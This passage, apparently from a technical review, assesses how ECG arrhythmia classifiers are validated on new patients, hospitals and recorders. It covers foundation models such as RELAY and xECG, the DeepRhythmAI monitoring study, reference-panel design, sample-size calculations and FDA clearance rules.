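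Neither figure is strong evidence of transfer. The MIT-BIH task was to distinguish atrial fibrillation from normal rhythm, with DS2 for training and DS1 for testing. Only two DS1 recordings, 201 and 203, contain atrial fibrillation, and the man in recording 201 is also in the training set, as recording 202. In the second test, only the beat classifier came from MIT-BIH. The developers trained and tested the rhythm network on the same Chapman–Shaoxing database, and chose λ by comparing results there. The gain was only about four percentage points, from an F1 of 83.2% to 87.4%.

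Hiding identity can also remove useful information. One woman supplies half of the S beats in MIT-BIH, so a network trained to hide the distinctive features of her ECG may also lose the features that identify those beats. The assessor should therefore ask for sensitivity by class with and without adversarial training. Another check is to freeze the network and train a new classifier to identify the patients from its features. If the classifier succeeds, adversarial training has not removed their identity. Failure is only weak evidence of how the network will perform on patients or recorders that were not in the training data.

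### Adding features with a fixed mathematical form

Other developers keep information about the patient's identity but add features they expect to vary less between people. *ECG-RAMBA* (2025) separates the shape of the beats from heart-rate statistics. Koopman methods describe the signal as a sum of patterns, each growing, fading or oscillating at its own fixed rate, and use the patterns' rates and strengths as features.

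*Robust ECG Classification under Patient-Wise Evaluation*, from a 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports that Koopman features alone predict less well than deep networks but behave more consistently across patients. Combining the two consistently improved robustness. The researchers leave validation on larger and more diverse clinical datasets to future work, so the finding covers new patients but not new hospitals.

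*Representation Stability in High-Dimensional Noisy Time Series via Koopman-Based Features* found that a combined model that included Koopman features had only a slightly higher F1 on new PTB-XL patients. When the researchers added noise and recalculated the Koopman features, these drifted and made the combined model worse, which is a serious weakness for use in a patch or watch.

*Electrocardiogram Classification with Transformers Using Koopman and Wavelet Features* (2026) shows how much results can depend on tuning. On a two-class task, tuning raised the F1 of a Koopman model from 0.697 to 0.786, while an ordinary network on the raw ECG reached 0.782. On four classes, the tuned model reached 0.764 and the ordinary network 0.700. However, adding wavelet features to the untuned version cut its four-class F1 from 0.771 to 0.533. An assessor should ask which patients' data were used for tuning.

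### Augmentation with noise, filters and missing leads

Augmentation adds altered copies of recordings to the training set. The developer might add muscle noise, apply another recorder's filter or delete some leads, while keeping the original label. This should make the network less likely to rely on details that vary between recorders.

An ECG's label must still be correct after data augmentation. Stretching a sinus rhythm of 65 beats a minute by 10% lowers the rate to 59, which makes it sinus bradycardia. A filter that erases the P wave can leave a label that the altered signal no longer supports.

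The best evidence on missing leads comes from RELAY, a network described in *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*. Its developers pretrained some versions on random subsets of the twelve leads and others on all twelve. Pretraining on random subsets raised the AUC by 1.8 to 3.9 points when only one or two leads were available. Leaving missing leads out instead of filling them with zeros helped more, raising the AUC by 5.6 to 6.4 points. With all twelve leads, the versions differed by at most 0.2 points, so an ordinary hospital test using all twelve would not have shown either gain.

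The developers simulated missing leads by removing leads from hospital ECGs. Recordings from a real patch also differ from hospital ECGs in their electrodes, filters and noise. The assessor should test a classifier trained on augmented data with a disturbance that was not in its training, and then on recordings from the real device.

*Comparative Analysis of Data Augmentation for Clinical ECG Classification with STAR* (2025) describes its five-fold cross-validation as "source-aware", but it pools all the recordings and balances the labels across the five folds. Because it doesn't hold out whole sources for testing, the results don't show whether the augmentation helps at a new hospital.

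### Training on several sources

Pooling recordings from several hospitals exposes the network to real variation in patients, recorders and working practice, but it doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere. When Gupta and colleagues trained on three hospital databases and tested on a fourth, average F1 was 0.11 to 0.33 lower than when they trained on the test hospital's own data. Pooling may still have helped, because a network trained on only one of the three databases might have done worse.

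Pooling can also create a new shortcut. Leinonen and colleagues found that a network can identify the source of an ECG with about 97% accuracy. Atrial flutter is about 60 times as common in their Shaoxing and Ningbo recordings as in the mainly German ones, so a pooled classifier could improve its training score by reporting flutter more readily when an ECG resembles those from Shaoxing or Ningbo. This would cause false alarms at a new hospital with similar recorders.

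To test whether training on more varied sources helps, the developer should train on one source, then two, then three, and test each version on the same held-out source. The total number of training recordings must stay the same, or any gain could come from more data. If the improvement levels off after two sources, a third similar hospital will probably add little.

### Pretraining on large collections

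An ECG foundation model is a network that learns from a very large collection of recordings before it is adapted to a specific task. Most learn without labels. In one common method, the developer hides parts of each recording and trains the network to fill them in. In another, called contrastive learning, the network learns to represent two altered copies of the same heartbeat similarly. The developer then either freezes the network and trains a small classifier on its features, or fine-tunes the whole network.

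Ayyub and colleagues combined both methods on a small scale, pretraining on heartbeats from one database and freezing the network before using it on another. All their splits keep each patient's recordings together. The table gives balanced accuracy:

| Test database | Pretrained on same database | Pretrained on another, without labels | Pretrained on another, with labels | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
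| MIT-BIH | 58.2% | 55.1% (INCART) | 42.8% | 48.2% |
| INCART | 38.3% | 36.7% (MIT-BIH) | 33.2% | 28.1% |
| Supraventricular | 64.6% | 55.6% (MIT-BIH) | 48.6% | 38.8% |

Pretraining without labels kept part of its advantage when the database changed. Pretraining with INCART labels did worse on MIT-BIH than a frozen network with random weights. But Ayyub and colleagues always trained the final small classifier on labelled beats from the test database, nearly 120,000 for INCART, so a hospital without labelled recordings couldn't reproduce these results. The INCART scores are also fragile, because a fifth of each one depends on two class Q beats.

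Pretraining often adds little when labels from the target source are plentiful. In *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (2025), some foundation models beat strong conventional networks after fine-tuning but only matched them when frozen. *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models* (2026) gives similar results for frozen models. On CPSC 2018, two frozen models had AUCs of 0.966 and 0.975, against 0.962 for a conventional network. The gap was larger on CPSC-Extra, at 0.907 and 0.902 against 0.852.

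A change of device is a harder test. RELAY's developers fine-tuned it and seven older foundation models on hospital ECGs, then ran them without retraining on recordings from a handheld device and a patch. These are the results for RELAY and the three older models with the highest twelve-lead scores:

| Model | Average AUC, twelve-lead tests | AUC, handheld | AUC, patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-CPC | 0.897 | 0.594 | 0.566 |
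| ECG-JEPA | 0.892 | 0.808 | 0.704 |
| ECGFounder | 0.890 | 0.806 | 0.632 |
| RELAY | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.815 |

The model with the best hospital score ranked last of the four on both devices. The columns cover different tasks, so the ranking is more informative than the size of each drop. For early atrial beats on the patch, no model had an AUC above 0.58, which is little better than chance.

Training on labeled recordings from the new device can hide this weakness. In *FOUND-AF*, ECGFounder did best overall at detecting atrial fibrillation in four databases, including the same handheld recordings, but the researchers first trained a small classifier on each database and then tested on other recordings from that database. Without such training, ECGFounder's AUC for atrial fibrillation on the handheld device was 0.779, compared with 0.876 for ECG-JEPA.

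The thresholds transferred even less well. RELAY's developers chose thresholds that gave 90% specificity for atrial fibrillation on hospital ECGs and applied them to the handheld recordings. Four of the older models then flagged almost everyone, and the other three each found at most 11% of the recordings with atrial fibrillation. RELAY did best, with a sensitivity of 98.7%, but its specificity was only 41.4%. If 2% of users had atrial fibrillation, about 97% of its positive results would be wrong.

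Pretraining on a very large ECG collection doesn't prevent performance from dropping in a new cohort. Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Deviation-Aware Pretraining for Cardiovascular Disease Detection from Electrocardiograms*, pretrained a network on about 919,000 ECGs and paired its features with three kinds of classifier. The AUCs were 0.80 to 0.81 on PTB-XL but 0.54 to 0.60 in a separate clinical cohort. Pretraining raised the AUC of a convolutional classifier by 0.10 on PTB-XL but only 0.03 in the cohort, while another classifier gained 0.02 on PTB-XL and 0.04 in the cohort. The diagnoses may also have differed between the two datasets, so the change of hospital may not explain the whole drop.

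*PACE-ECG* (2026) pretrains a model on pairs of ECGs recorded from the same patient at different times. The model's lead over a rival was larger at two other hospitals than at the one where it was trained. For predicting death after a heart attack, the lead was 1.9% at the training hospital and 5.6% and 6.9% at the other two. For predicting heart failure, it was 4.0% at the training hospital and 10.3% and 11.0% at the others. Neither task involves detecting an arrhythmia.

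### Fine-tuning on a small sample from the new source

In *ADAPTOOD*, Vavaroutas, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a method that calculates a score, *D*, for how much new recordings differ from those used for pretraining, and uses it to decide how many of the network's layers to retrain. The method then searches for good training settings and fine-tunes those layers on 100 to 1,000 labelled samples.

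According to the text describing the method, the number of retrained layers is proportional to the difference *D*, but both formulas for this number give lower values as *D* rises. One multiplies the total number of layers by 1 − *D*, so with ten layers, eight would be retrained if *D* were 0.2 and two if *D* were 0.8. An assessor would need to ask whether the code follows the text or the formulas.

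On MIT-BIH, ADAPTOOD told normal from abnormal beats with 95.3% accuracy and 82.0% sensitivity. Sensitivity was 59.5% for ordinary transfer learning and 74.0% for the best of the other adaptation methods. But Vavaroutas and colleagues picked the 1,000 training beats at random and don't describe a split by patient. The test set of 21,892 beats is one fifth of the collection, which suggests a random split. If so, training included an average of about 21 labelled beats from each person, and the gain resembles the gain from adapting a model to each patient. The researchers also didn't test a version with a fixed number of retrained layers, so the gain can't be attributed to the difference score.

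A hospital considering this method should set aside some of its patients before fine-tuning and test only on them. It should also compare the result with that of ordinary fine-tuning on the same labelled samples.

### Why a better training method still needs a new test

Training can prepare a classifier only for differences that appear in its data or that the developer simulated. A new hospital may use a monitor that redraws pacing artefacts, or have many patients on a drug that was rare in the training data. Its cardiologists may also distinguish flutter from fibrillation differently.

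Choosing the best of several methods also inflates its score. Suppose a developer compares ten methods on DS2, and all of them are truly 95% accurate. With the effective sample size of 219 estimated earlier, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the errors were independent, the best method would score about 97.3% on average, by luck. Testing all ten on the same patients makes the effect smaller, but an unbiased score requires patients whose data weren't used to choose the method. *Beyond MIT-BIH* tested xECG, a foundation model fine-tuned on both INCART and MIT-BIH, on such patients from MIMIC-IV-ECG, and the model failed in two ways.

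## Running an external validation

An external validation tests a finished, unchanged classifier on patients from a source that was not used to develop it. The xECG test comes close to this. In *BenchECG and xECG*, Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues (2025) pretrained the network on millions of ECGs from Brazil, China and St Petersburg. None of these ECGs came from the two collections used in the later test. One of those collections, MIMIC-IV-ECG, comes from the successor of the hospital that supplied MIT-BIH, but its patients were recorded decades later, on newer equipment.

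### How xECG failed on hospital ECGs

xECG had the best average score in a benchmark comparison by its own developers. After fine-tuning on part of CPSC 2018, it reached an AUC of 0.981 on held-out recordings from the same collection. For *Beyond MIT-BIH*, the same group fine-tuned xECG to label individual beats, using only INCART and MIT-BIH, and then ran it on 706,073 recordings from MIMIC-IV-ECG and 6,871 from CPSC 2018.

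xECG miscounted heartbeats. It cuts the signal into patches of fixed length and labels each patch, so a beat that crosses a boundary can produce two labels. To avoid counting such a beat twice, the researchers treated neighbouring patches with the same label as one beat. This works only if an empty patch separates one beat from the next. If each patch lasts 0.4 seconds, there is always an empty patch between beats at 60 beats a minute. At 150 beats a minute, every patch contains a beat, and if all the beats are normal, the program merges the 25 beats of a ten-second ECG into one.

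The correlation between the model's beat counts and the reference counts was 0.678 overall, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Among recordings with a heart rate above 120 beats per minute, it was −0.420. The negative correlation fits the explanation that the program merges more beats as the heart beats faster. A test that takes beat positions from the annotations, as many MIT-BIH tests do, can't detect this fault.

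The researchers corrected the fault by training the network to find R peaks and classify beats at the same time. The correlation rose to 0.961 overall and 0.776 at fast heart rates. An assessor should also ask for the average difference in beats per recording, because a correlation doesn't measure whether the counts are right. A program that counted every beat twice would have a correlation of 1. The improved figures come from the same recordings that revealed the fault. If the researchers designed the correction after seeing those results, it still needs a test on new recordings.

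The repaired model's R-peak F1 on MIT-BIH was 0.996 when any mark within 150 ms counted as correct. Lunelli and colleagues consider that tolerance too lenient to tell good detectors apart, and use 20 ms instead. A 150 ms error does no harm when counting beats, but it would change a 0.8-second RR interval by nearly a fifth.

The repair did nothing for the other fault, which was false alarms. The researchers counted a recording as positive if the model found a ventricular ectopic beat in it:

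| Test collection | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| CPSC 2018 | 93.0% | 50.1% |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | 82.6% | 64.8% |

In CPSC 2018, half of the recordings the model flagged as positive were false positives. Most of these came from right bundle branch block, atrial fibrillation and early atrial beats. In MIMIC-IV-ECG, 52.5% of the false positives contained conduction defects and 25.8% contained atrial fibrillation. All of these conditions can produce wide beats that resemble ventricular ones. By PhysioNet's counts, only four of the 22 recordings in DS1, the usual MIT-BIH training set, contain many beats with bundle branch block, so the model had few examples from which to learn the difference.

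The change of unit from beats to recordings accounts for part of the drop in PPV, but probably not all of it. One wrongly labelled beat is enough to make a whole recording positive, so recording-level results are bound to look worse. On MIT-BIH, the model's F1 for class V was 0.973. If its sensitivity and PPV were about equal and the test set was DS2, it wrongly labelled about 87 of 46,491 other beats as V, or 0.19%. At that rate, about 4% of 20-beat recordings would produce a false alarm. If one recording in ten truly contained a ventricular ectopic beat, the PPV would be about 74%.

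Some of the false alarms may be correct findings that the reference labels missed, since labels in collections this large come partly from reports by the ECG machine's own software. Nobody can relabel 706,073 recordings by hand, but a panel could settle the question by reading a few hundred of the disputed ones.

### Freezing the classifier and writing the protocol

The developer starts by freezing everything that can change a label: the network's weights, the thresholds, the filter, the resampling step, the QRS detector, the rules that turn beats into rhythms, and the rule for when to abstain. Somebody outside the development team should keep a copy. A trial run on a few recordings from the new site will expose a wrong sampling rate or wrong units, but the developer must leave those recordings out of the test.

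Each frozen version needs a number because products change. Johnson and colleagues tested version 3.1 of DeepRhythmAI on two-lead recordings. Three months after they published, the FDA (2025) cleared a version that the maker, Medicalgorithmics, had modified to also read single-lead patches. The published results don't cover single-lead recordings, so a clinic that uses single-lead patches needs other evidence.

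The researchers should then write a protocol, date it and register it publicly before anyone runs the classifier. In it, they repeat the intended use, the unit of counting and the pass marks, list the subgroups they will report separately, and define how they will handle unreadable recordings and when the classifier's label counts as a match. Johnson and colleagues required at least 80% agreement with the cardiologists in beat type and duration for sustained fast rhythms, and 90% in duration for pauses. For heart block, any such event in the strip was enough. These rules can decide whether a classifier passes. One that marks 25 of 34 seconds of atrial fibrillation has covered 74% of it, which fails at 80% but would pass at 70%.

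### Choosing the patients

The test should include consecutive patients, or a random sample of patients, from the intended setting, all wearing the intended recorder. Either method stops researchers from picking the clearest recordings. They should log every exclusion and the reason for it, because a test that leaves out the noisiest tenth of recordings doesn't measure how the classifier performs in its intended use.

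Old recordings are cheaper, but they often lack details such as pacemaker settings. In a prospective study, researchers enrol patients before recording their ECGs, so they can collect the details they need. Rantula, Lipponen and colleagues (2026) used this design in *A Deep Neural Network for Interpreting Wearable Electrocardiogram Data in Atrial Fibrillation*.

People with and without the arrhythmia must come from the same stream of patients. Otherwise, a classifier can separate the groups by how their ECGs were recorded and printed instead of by differences in their hearts. This may have happened with a program discussed in the European Society of Cardiology's *ECG Analysis to Predict Cardiovascular Diseases*, a commentary by cardiologists. The program sorted ECG printouts into four groups, including current and past heart attacks, with an accuracy of up to 99.29%. The commentators found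 that one dataset used a low-pass filter of 100 Hz and earlier ones 25 Hz, and that the leads were arranged differently on the page. Testing at a new hospital that records everybody on the same machine would remove these differences.

### Building the reference standard

One cardiologist's labels are not a good enough reference. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* cites a test in which the average cardiologist had an F1 of 0.780 against a committee's labels, while the network scored 0.837. If single cardiologists had supplied the labels, many of the network's apparent errors would have been the cardiologists' mistakes.

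Panels do better because readers can correct each other's mistakes. If three readers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right in

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

of cases. The real gain is smaller, since a strip that confuses one cardiologist is likely to confuse the others.

For a rare arrhythmia, even small errors in the reference labels can badly distort the result. Suppose 70 of 10,000 patients have ventricular tachycardia, and a reader finds all 70 but also wrongly diagnoses it in 1% of the others (99 people). A perfect classifier would then appear to miss 99 of 169 cases, a sensitivity of 41%. The panel should therefore recheck every positive label.

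The readers should label each recording without seeing the classifier's output or each other's answers, and then discuss their disagreements. Johnson and colleagues had 17 panels of three readers, mostly cardiologists, label every beat this way, which they estimated took more than 30 hours per reader and over 1,500 hours in total. They also mixed in strips of sinus rhythm and noise so that the readers couldn't assume each strip contained an arrhythmia.

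The readers were not fully blinded, because their screens showed DeepRhythmAI's marks for the QRS complexes it had found, though not its labels. Readers could move, delete or add marks, but a tired reader may accept them as they are and overlook a beat that DeepRhythmAI missed. A stricter design would take the marks from an unrelated detector.

No panel can read two weeks of ECG from thousands of people, so researchers usually show the panel only the episodes that the classifier or a technician has flagged. This can inflate the classifier's measured sensitivity, an error epidemiologists call verification bias. Suppose 100 patients have an arrhythmia. The classifier finds 90 of them, a technician finds 80, and eight are missed by both. The panel then sees only 92 of the patients, so the classifier's sensitivity appears to be 90 of 92, or 97.8%, instead of 90%.

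Researchers can address this by having the panel read some stretches that nobody flagged. If the panel reads a random 1% of them and finds two arrhythmias, the best estimate is that the rest contain about 200 more. That estimate is very rough because it rests on only two findings. Researchers can make it more precise by sampling more heavily from stretches that the classifier scored just below its threshold, then correcting for the uneven sampling. They can also run an unrelated program at a very low threshold and show the panel whatever it flags.

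### How many patients the test needs

The number of true cases limits how precisely a test can measure sensitivity. For an expected sensitivity Se and a margin of error *d*, the usual formula is

cases = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / *d*².

With Se = 0.95 and *d* = 0.05, this gives 73 cases. If 0.7% of patients have the arrhythmia, finding 73 cases takes about 10,400 patients. The table does the same sum for five arrhythmias, using the approximate shares of patients in whom Johnson and colleagues confirmed them:

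| Arrhythmia | Share of patients | Patients needed for 73 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, 30 seconds or more | 12.6% | 580 |
| Supraventricular tachycardia, 30 seconds or more | 5.9% | 1,240 |
| Pause of 3.5 seconds or more | 2.9% | 2,500 |
| Third-degree heart block | 0.8% | 9,100 |
| Ventricular tachycardia, 10 seconds or more | 0.7% | 10,400 |

In third-degree heart block, no impulses get from the atria to the ventricles.

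A study of 600 people can therefore be large enough for atrial fibrillation but nearly useless for ventricular tachycardia, because it would include only about four cases. The formula also slightly underestimates the uncertainty when sensitivity is near 100%. If the classifier finds 69 of 73 cases (94.5%), the exact 95% confidence interval is 86.6% to 98.5%, so it would fail a test that requires a lower limit of at least 90%. If it finds 190 of 200 cases, the lower limit is 91%, but at 0.7% prevalence a study would need more than 28,000 patients to include that many cases.

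A classifier that misses no arrhythmias in 300 cases could still have a true miss rate of 1%. If the true miss rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 cases is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *q* is 1%. When a validation finds no misses, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

These figures assume one case per patient, because further episodes from the same person add little information. Each subgroup that needs a separate sensitivity estimate also needs 73 cases. If 8% of patients had paced ECGs and ventricular tachycardia were as common in them as in other patients, a consecutive sample would need about 130,000 people to include 73 such cases. Recruiting paced patients separately would require far fewer people.

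### Running the test once and reporting it

Somebody who doesn't work for the developer should hold the reference labels and release them only after receiving the classifier's output. If the results expose a bug, the developer should report them anyway, fix the bug and recruit new patients to test the fixed classifier. If the classifier is fine-tuned on some of the new hospital's recordings, the test is no longer external, even if the scores come from the remaining recordings.

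The report should give the number of true positives, false positives and misses for each arrhythmia, with confidence intervals, and the number of recordings for which the classifier gave no answer. It should give the same figures for each subgroup in the protocol. Sedha (2026) reports that a detector of atrial fibrillation and flutter maintained high performance across ages, other illnesses, coexisting arrhythmias and poor-quality recordings. The subgroups should also include bundle branch block and pacing, given how xECG failed.

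### DeepRhythmAI on 14,606 patients

Johnson and colleagues examined what would happen if a network replaced the technicians who read long ECG recordings. They took a random sample of 14,606 people whom American doctors had referred for monitoring between 2016 and 2019, with 211,010 days of recordings. In their ordinary work, 167 technicians had already labelled these recordings with help from older software. The researchers then ran the network, DeepRhythmAI, on the same recordings, none of which had been used to develop it.

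A program searched the recordings in random order to choose strips for the panels to read. Wherever the network or the technician had reported an arrhythmia, the program could cut out a 34-second strip, but it took at most one per patient for each method and type of arrhythmia. The search for each of the five critical arrhythmias ended at 500 strips or when the recordings ran out. The panels' verdicts could be converted into rates per patient by dividing by the number of recordings searched, which earlier studies of selected strips couldn't do. The panels labelled 5,235 strips, of which 2,236 had been chosen as critical arrhythmias.

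The table gives the number of patients per 1,000, from the charts published by Johnson and colleagues:

| Arrhythmia | Network: found / missed / false | Technicians: found / missed / false |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 124.4 / 1.1 / 26.7 | 114.7 / 12.0 / 14.3 |
| Supraventricular tachycardia | 57.8 / 1.6 / 24.1 | 34.9 / 20.6 / 18.1 |
| Pause | 29.4 / 0.0 / 15.4 | 23.2 / 5.6 / 2.1 |
| Third-degree heart block | 7.4 / 0.3 / 7.0 | 4.2 / 3.8 / 1.3 |
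| Ventricular tachycardia | 6.6 / 0.1 / 17.7 | 4.6 / 2.5 / 2.2 |

Overall, the network's sensitivity was 98.6%, compared with 80.3% for the technicians. The network missed 3.2 arrhythmias per 1,000 patients, while the technicians missed 44.3. The risk of a missed diagnosis was 14.1 times as high with a technician (95% confidence interval 10.4 to 19.0). This ratio rose from 7.8 for recordings of one or two days to 17.9 for those of eight days or more, perhaps because technicians tire or run out of time on longer recordings.

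The more widely quoted ratio of 17 comes from a secondary analysis that didn't count a critical arrhythmia as missed if it was labelled as a different critical arrhythmia. The miss rates were then 2.3 and 39.4 per 1,000, a ratio of 16.9. This method is reasonable because the doctor would see the strip either way, but the main result is 14.1.

The network also raised more false alarms. For every 1,000 patients, it found two more with ventricular tachycardia than the technicians did, but it also made 15.5 more false findings of it, and its PPV was 27.2%. The network's average PPV across arrhythmias was 71.3%, but this mostly reflects atrial fibrillation and supraventricular tachycardia. Its PPVs for pauses, heart block and ventricular tachycardia were all below 70%. Johnson and colleagues call the network safe partly because the average exceeds 70%, a benchmark they took from a blood test for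 heart attacks.

Hospitals planning their workload need to know how the study counted false alarms, because the article gives two different rates. The network's figures in the table add up to 91 false findings per 1,000 patients, or about one for every 11 recordings. The article also gives 12 false positives per 1,000 days, or one for every six recordings. The rates may differ because one counts patients and the other counts episodes.

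Arrhythmias that both the network and the technicians missed remain uncounted. If their misses were independent, the number would be the arrhythmias that only the network found (44.3) times those that only the technicians found (3.2), divided by those that both found (about 181). That gives an estimated 0.8 per 1,000 patients, which would barely matter.

But the misses are probably not independent, because a faint or noisy episode is hard for any method to detect. Johnson and colleagues argue that such cases would lower both sensitivities without changing which one is higher. That is right, but the ratio of the miss rates would fall considerably. If both methods had missed another five arrhythmias per 1,000 patients, the miss rates would be 8.2 and 49.3 per 1,000, and the ratio would fall from about 14 to 6. With another 20, it would be 2.8. Ruling out a joint miss rate above five per 1,000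 would take about 600 complete recordings in which experts found nothing, or about 8,400 days of ECG. The ratio of 14.1 is therefore best read as an upper estimate.

The scoring rule also favours high sensitivity, because the classifier needed to detect only one episode per patient. If misses were independent, a classifier that caught 60% of episodes would identify 99% of patients who had five episodes.

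All the recordings came from one device, the PocketECG, which records leads II and III at 300 samples a second. Medicalgorithmics makes both the recorder and the network, and the network converts every recording to that rate, so its training recordings probably came from the same device. If so, the study tested the network on new patients but not on a new recorder, and it is not an external validation in the strict sense.

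The company also provided the technology, the data curation and the statistical analyses. Three of its employees and one former employee are authors, and some of them wrote the program that selected the strips. Johnson received consulting fees from the company, but only after she had designed the study. She also served on a panel. As safeguards, the steering committee included no employees, the analyses followed plans made in advance, and the panels didn't know why a strip had been chosen. But the network's code is secret, and researchers who want to check the results have to request the data from Johnson and pay a preparation fee. A repeat of the study by an independent team would be more useful than a larger study by the same team.

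The article gives no separate results for patients with pacemakers. The FDA summary describes several of the product's functions, including its identification of ventricular arrhythmias, as "non-paced". It also says that the software is not for alarm devices and that professionals should review and confirm its results. The 98.6% figure is therefore not evidence of how the software performs in paced patients or in a bedside monitor.

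### Why the two results differ

| | xECG | DeepRhythmAI |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled training data | Beats from at most 54 people | 60,549 strips, from a pool of 69,706 recordings |
| Test data | 712,944 short hospital ECGs | Long recordings from 14,606 people |
| Recorder | Different from training | Probably the same as in training |
| Reference labels | Mostly those supplied with the collections | Panels of three, for 5,235 strips |
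| Main weakness found | PPV of 50.1% for ventricular ectopic beats | PPV of 27.2% for ventricular tachycardia |

DeepRhythmAI had far more labelled examples, and its test data were much more like its training data. It also uses heart-rate trends over a long stretch of recording, which help establish what is normal for the patient. Any of these differences could explain its better results, but neither study tested them separately. To find out, someone would have to train both networks on the same recordings and test them on the same patients.

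xECG faced the harder test. Its developers moved it from long recordings to short ones and from a handful of patients to hundreds of thousands, with no examples from the new collections. DeepRhythmAI might also do badly on ten-second hospital ECGs, but that is not its intended use. For a clinic with PocketECG recorders, the DeepRhythmAI study is direct evidence. For one with another recorder, it is mainly a reason to run a similar test.

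The comparison also shows that a large test set is not enough on its own. The xECG test had about 136 times as many recordings as DeepRhythmAI's had strips, but its results don't show how many of the false alarms were label errors. Neither study published separate results for paced patients or measured whether the classifier improved patient outcomes.

### When external scores hold up

ECG-XPLAIM, an open-source convolutional network, kept most of its performance at a new hospital. Its developers trained it on ten-second ECGs from MIMIC-IV-ECG, using up to 50,000 examples per class, and tested it on the mainly German PTB-XL collection. Clinicians checked the labels of the whole PTB-XL test set.

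| Finding | Sensitivity, MIMIC-IV-ECG | Sensitivity, PTB-XL | Specificity, MIMIC-IV-ECG | Specificity, PTB-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 89.7% | 95.4% | 93.9% | 96.4% |
| Left bundle branch block | 94.5% | 99.0% | 98.2% | 92.7% |
| Paced rhythm | 92.7% | 96.0% | 98.3% | 98.8% |
| Left anterior fascicular block | 92.8% | 71.4% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Long QT | 93.0% | 69.1% | 89.7% | 86.4% |
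| Wolff–Parkinson–White pattern | 99.0% | 77.3% | 95.0% | 97.3% |

The first three held up well, but sensitivity for the others fell by more than 20 points. In long QT, the ventricles take too long to recover, and hospitals use different formulas to correct the measurement for heart rate. Left anterior fascicular block affects one branch of the left bundle, and doctors diagnose it partly from the heart's electrical axis. The network had only about 600 training examples of the Wolff–Parkinson–White pattern, in which an extra pathway activates the ventricles early. Common, clearly defined findings seem to transfer best, at least between two collections of ten-second, twelve-lead ECGs.

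Even the good results depend on the comparison group. Another test on PTB-XL apparently mixed recordings of all the conditions under study, and the network's specificity for atrial fibrillation was 84.9% instead of 96.4%. If 7.2% of patients had atrial fibrillation, as in the German recordings that Leinonen and colleagues counted, the lower specificity would reduce the PPV from 67% to 33%. Testing the network on consecutive patients would show which figure is closer to the PPV in a hospital.

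The result for paced rhythm is encouraging because the network detected pacing at a hospital whose data it had not been trained on. It used unfiltered signals sampled at 500 Hz, and its sensitivity for pacing dropped when the developers applied a filter that kept only 0.5 to 40 Hz. As with the earlier pacing detectors, detecting pacing doesn't show that the network can detect arrhythmias in paced patients.

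### One place and one time

A good result from an external validation at one hospital, in one period, may not hold at the next hospital, which may have a different recorder, older patients or different labelling practices. Pfeifer, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn that tests at a single institution may overestimate performance, and they validated a network for atrial fibrillation at several centres.

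The objection is sound, and a larger sample from the same hospital doesn't answer it. More patients narrow the confidence interval for that hospital, but only more hospitals reveal how much performance varies between them. Suppose five hospitals measure sensitivities of 96%, 95%, 93%, 90% and 84%. The average is 91.6% and the standard deviation 4.8 points. With five hospitals, the range in which a sixth should fall 95% of the time is

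91.6 ± 2.78 × 4.8 × √(1 + 1/5),

or from about 77% up to 100%. The 2.78 is the statistical multiplier for so small a sample. A buyer at the sixth hospital would be unwise to count on 91.6%.

The choice of hospitals matters as much as the number. Results from five clinics with the same recorder and similar patients would agree closely and give false confidence. Validation is more informative when the sites differ in whatever is most likely to make the classifier fail, such as the recorder, the share of patients with bundle branch block or the types of pacemaker. Leave-source-out testing during development can suggest which differences matter.

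Validation also needs to account for changes over time, because DeepRhythmAI's test recordings ended in 2019 and newer forms of pacing have spread since then. A hospital can repeat part of the test on its own recent recordings, using the frozen version of the classifier and a local panel. At the rate of atrial fibrillation in the DeepRhythmAI study, about 580 patients would include 73 cases, enough to detect a large drop in sensitivity for that arrhythmia. Few hospitals could collect enough cases of ventricular tachycardia on their own, so several with the same recorder would have to pool theirs.

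## What regulators and standards require

In the United States, a company can usually sell an arrhythmia classifier without testing it at a new hospital. It must show that the classifier is about as safe and effective as one already on the market, and can often do so with stored recordings. European law requires clinical evidence but leaves much of the test design to the maker. An assessor therefore needs to see the test data behind an American clearance or a European CE mark.

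### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and arrhythmia software is normally in Class II. The maker files a 510(k) notification, which compares the product with an earlier device called the predicate. The FDA clears the product if it has the same intended use as the predicate and its technical differences raise no new kind of safety question. If no suitable predicate exists, the maker can ask the FDA to create a new device type through the De Novo route.

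The intended use largely determines which rule applies:

| Rule (21 CFR) | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 870.1025 | Arrhythmia detectors and alarms |
| 870.2340 | Electrocardiographs, including software that gives a diagnostic statement |
| 870.1425 | Computers that calculate measurements from electrodes or other sensors |
| 870.2345 | ECG software sold directly to the public, such as watch apps |
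| 870.2380 | Software that flags possible heart disease, but not arrhythmias |

One product can come under several rules. Innolitics' *DeepRhythmAI*, a copy of the 2025 clearance documents, lists the first three for that network.

ECG software for the public faces a stricter test than most software for professionals. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Electrocardiograph software for over-the-counter use* requires clinical testing under the expected conditions of use. The maker must show that the device records a good enough ECG and report the algorithm's sensitivity, along with its specificity or positive predictive value. The stricter test makes some sense because a watch wearer has nobody to check the result, although professional review mostly catches false alarms, not missed arrhythmias.

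### What the FDA asks of the test data

For arrhythmia detectors and alarms, the main document is still FDA's *Arrhythmia Detector and Alarm* (2003). The regulation makes this guidance a "special control", according to FindLaw's *Arrhythmia detector and alarm (including ST–segment measurement and alarm)*. A maker must address the risks it lists, either by following its recommendations or by giving equivalent assurance some other way. For the test data, it recommends that makers:

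- test on at least two databases;
- not test on the database they used to develop the algorithm;
- have at least three qualified cardiologists label the rhythms;
- use real patients' recordings, with simulated ones only for arrhythmias too rare to collect;
- label the device only for the arrhythmias on which they tested it.

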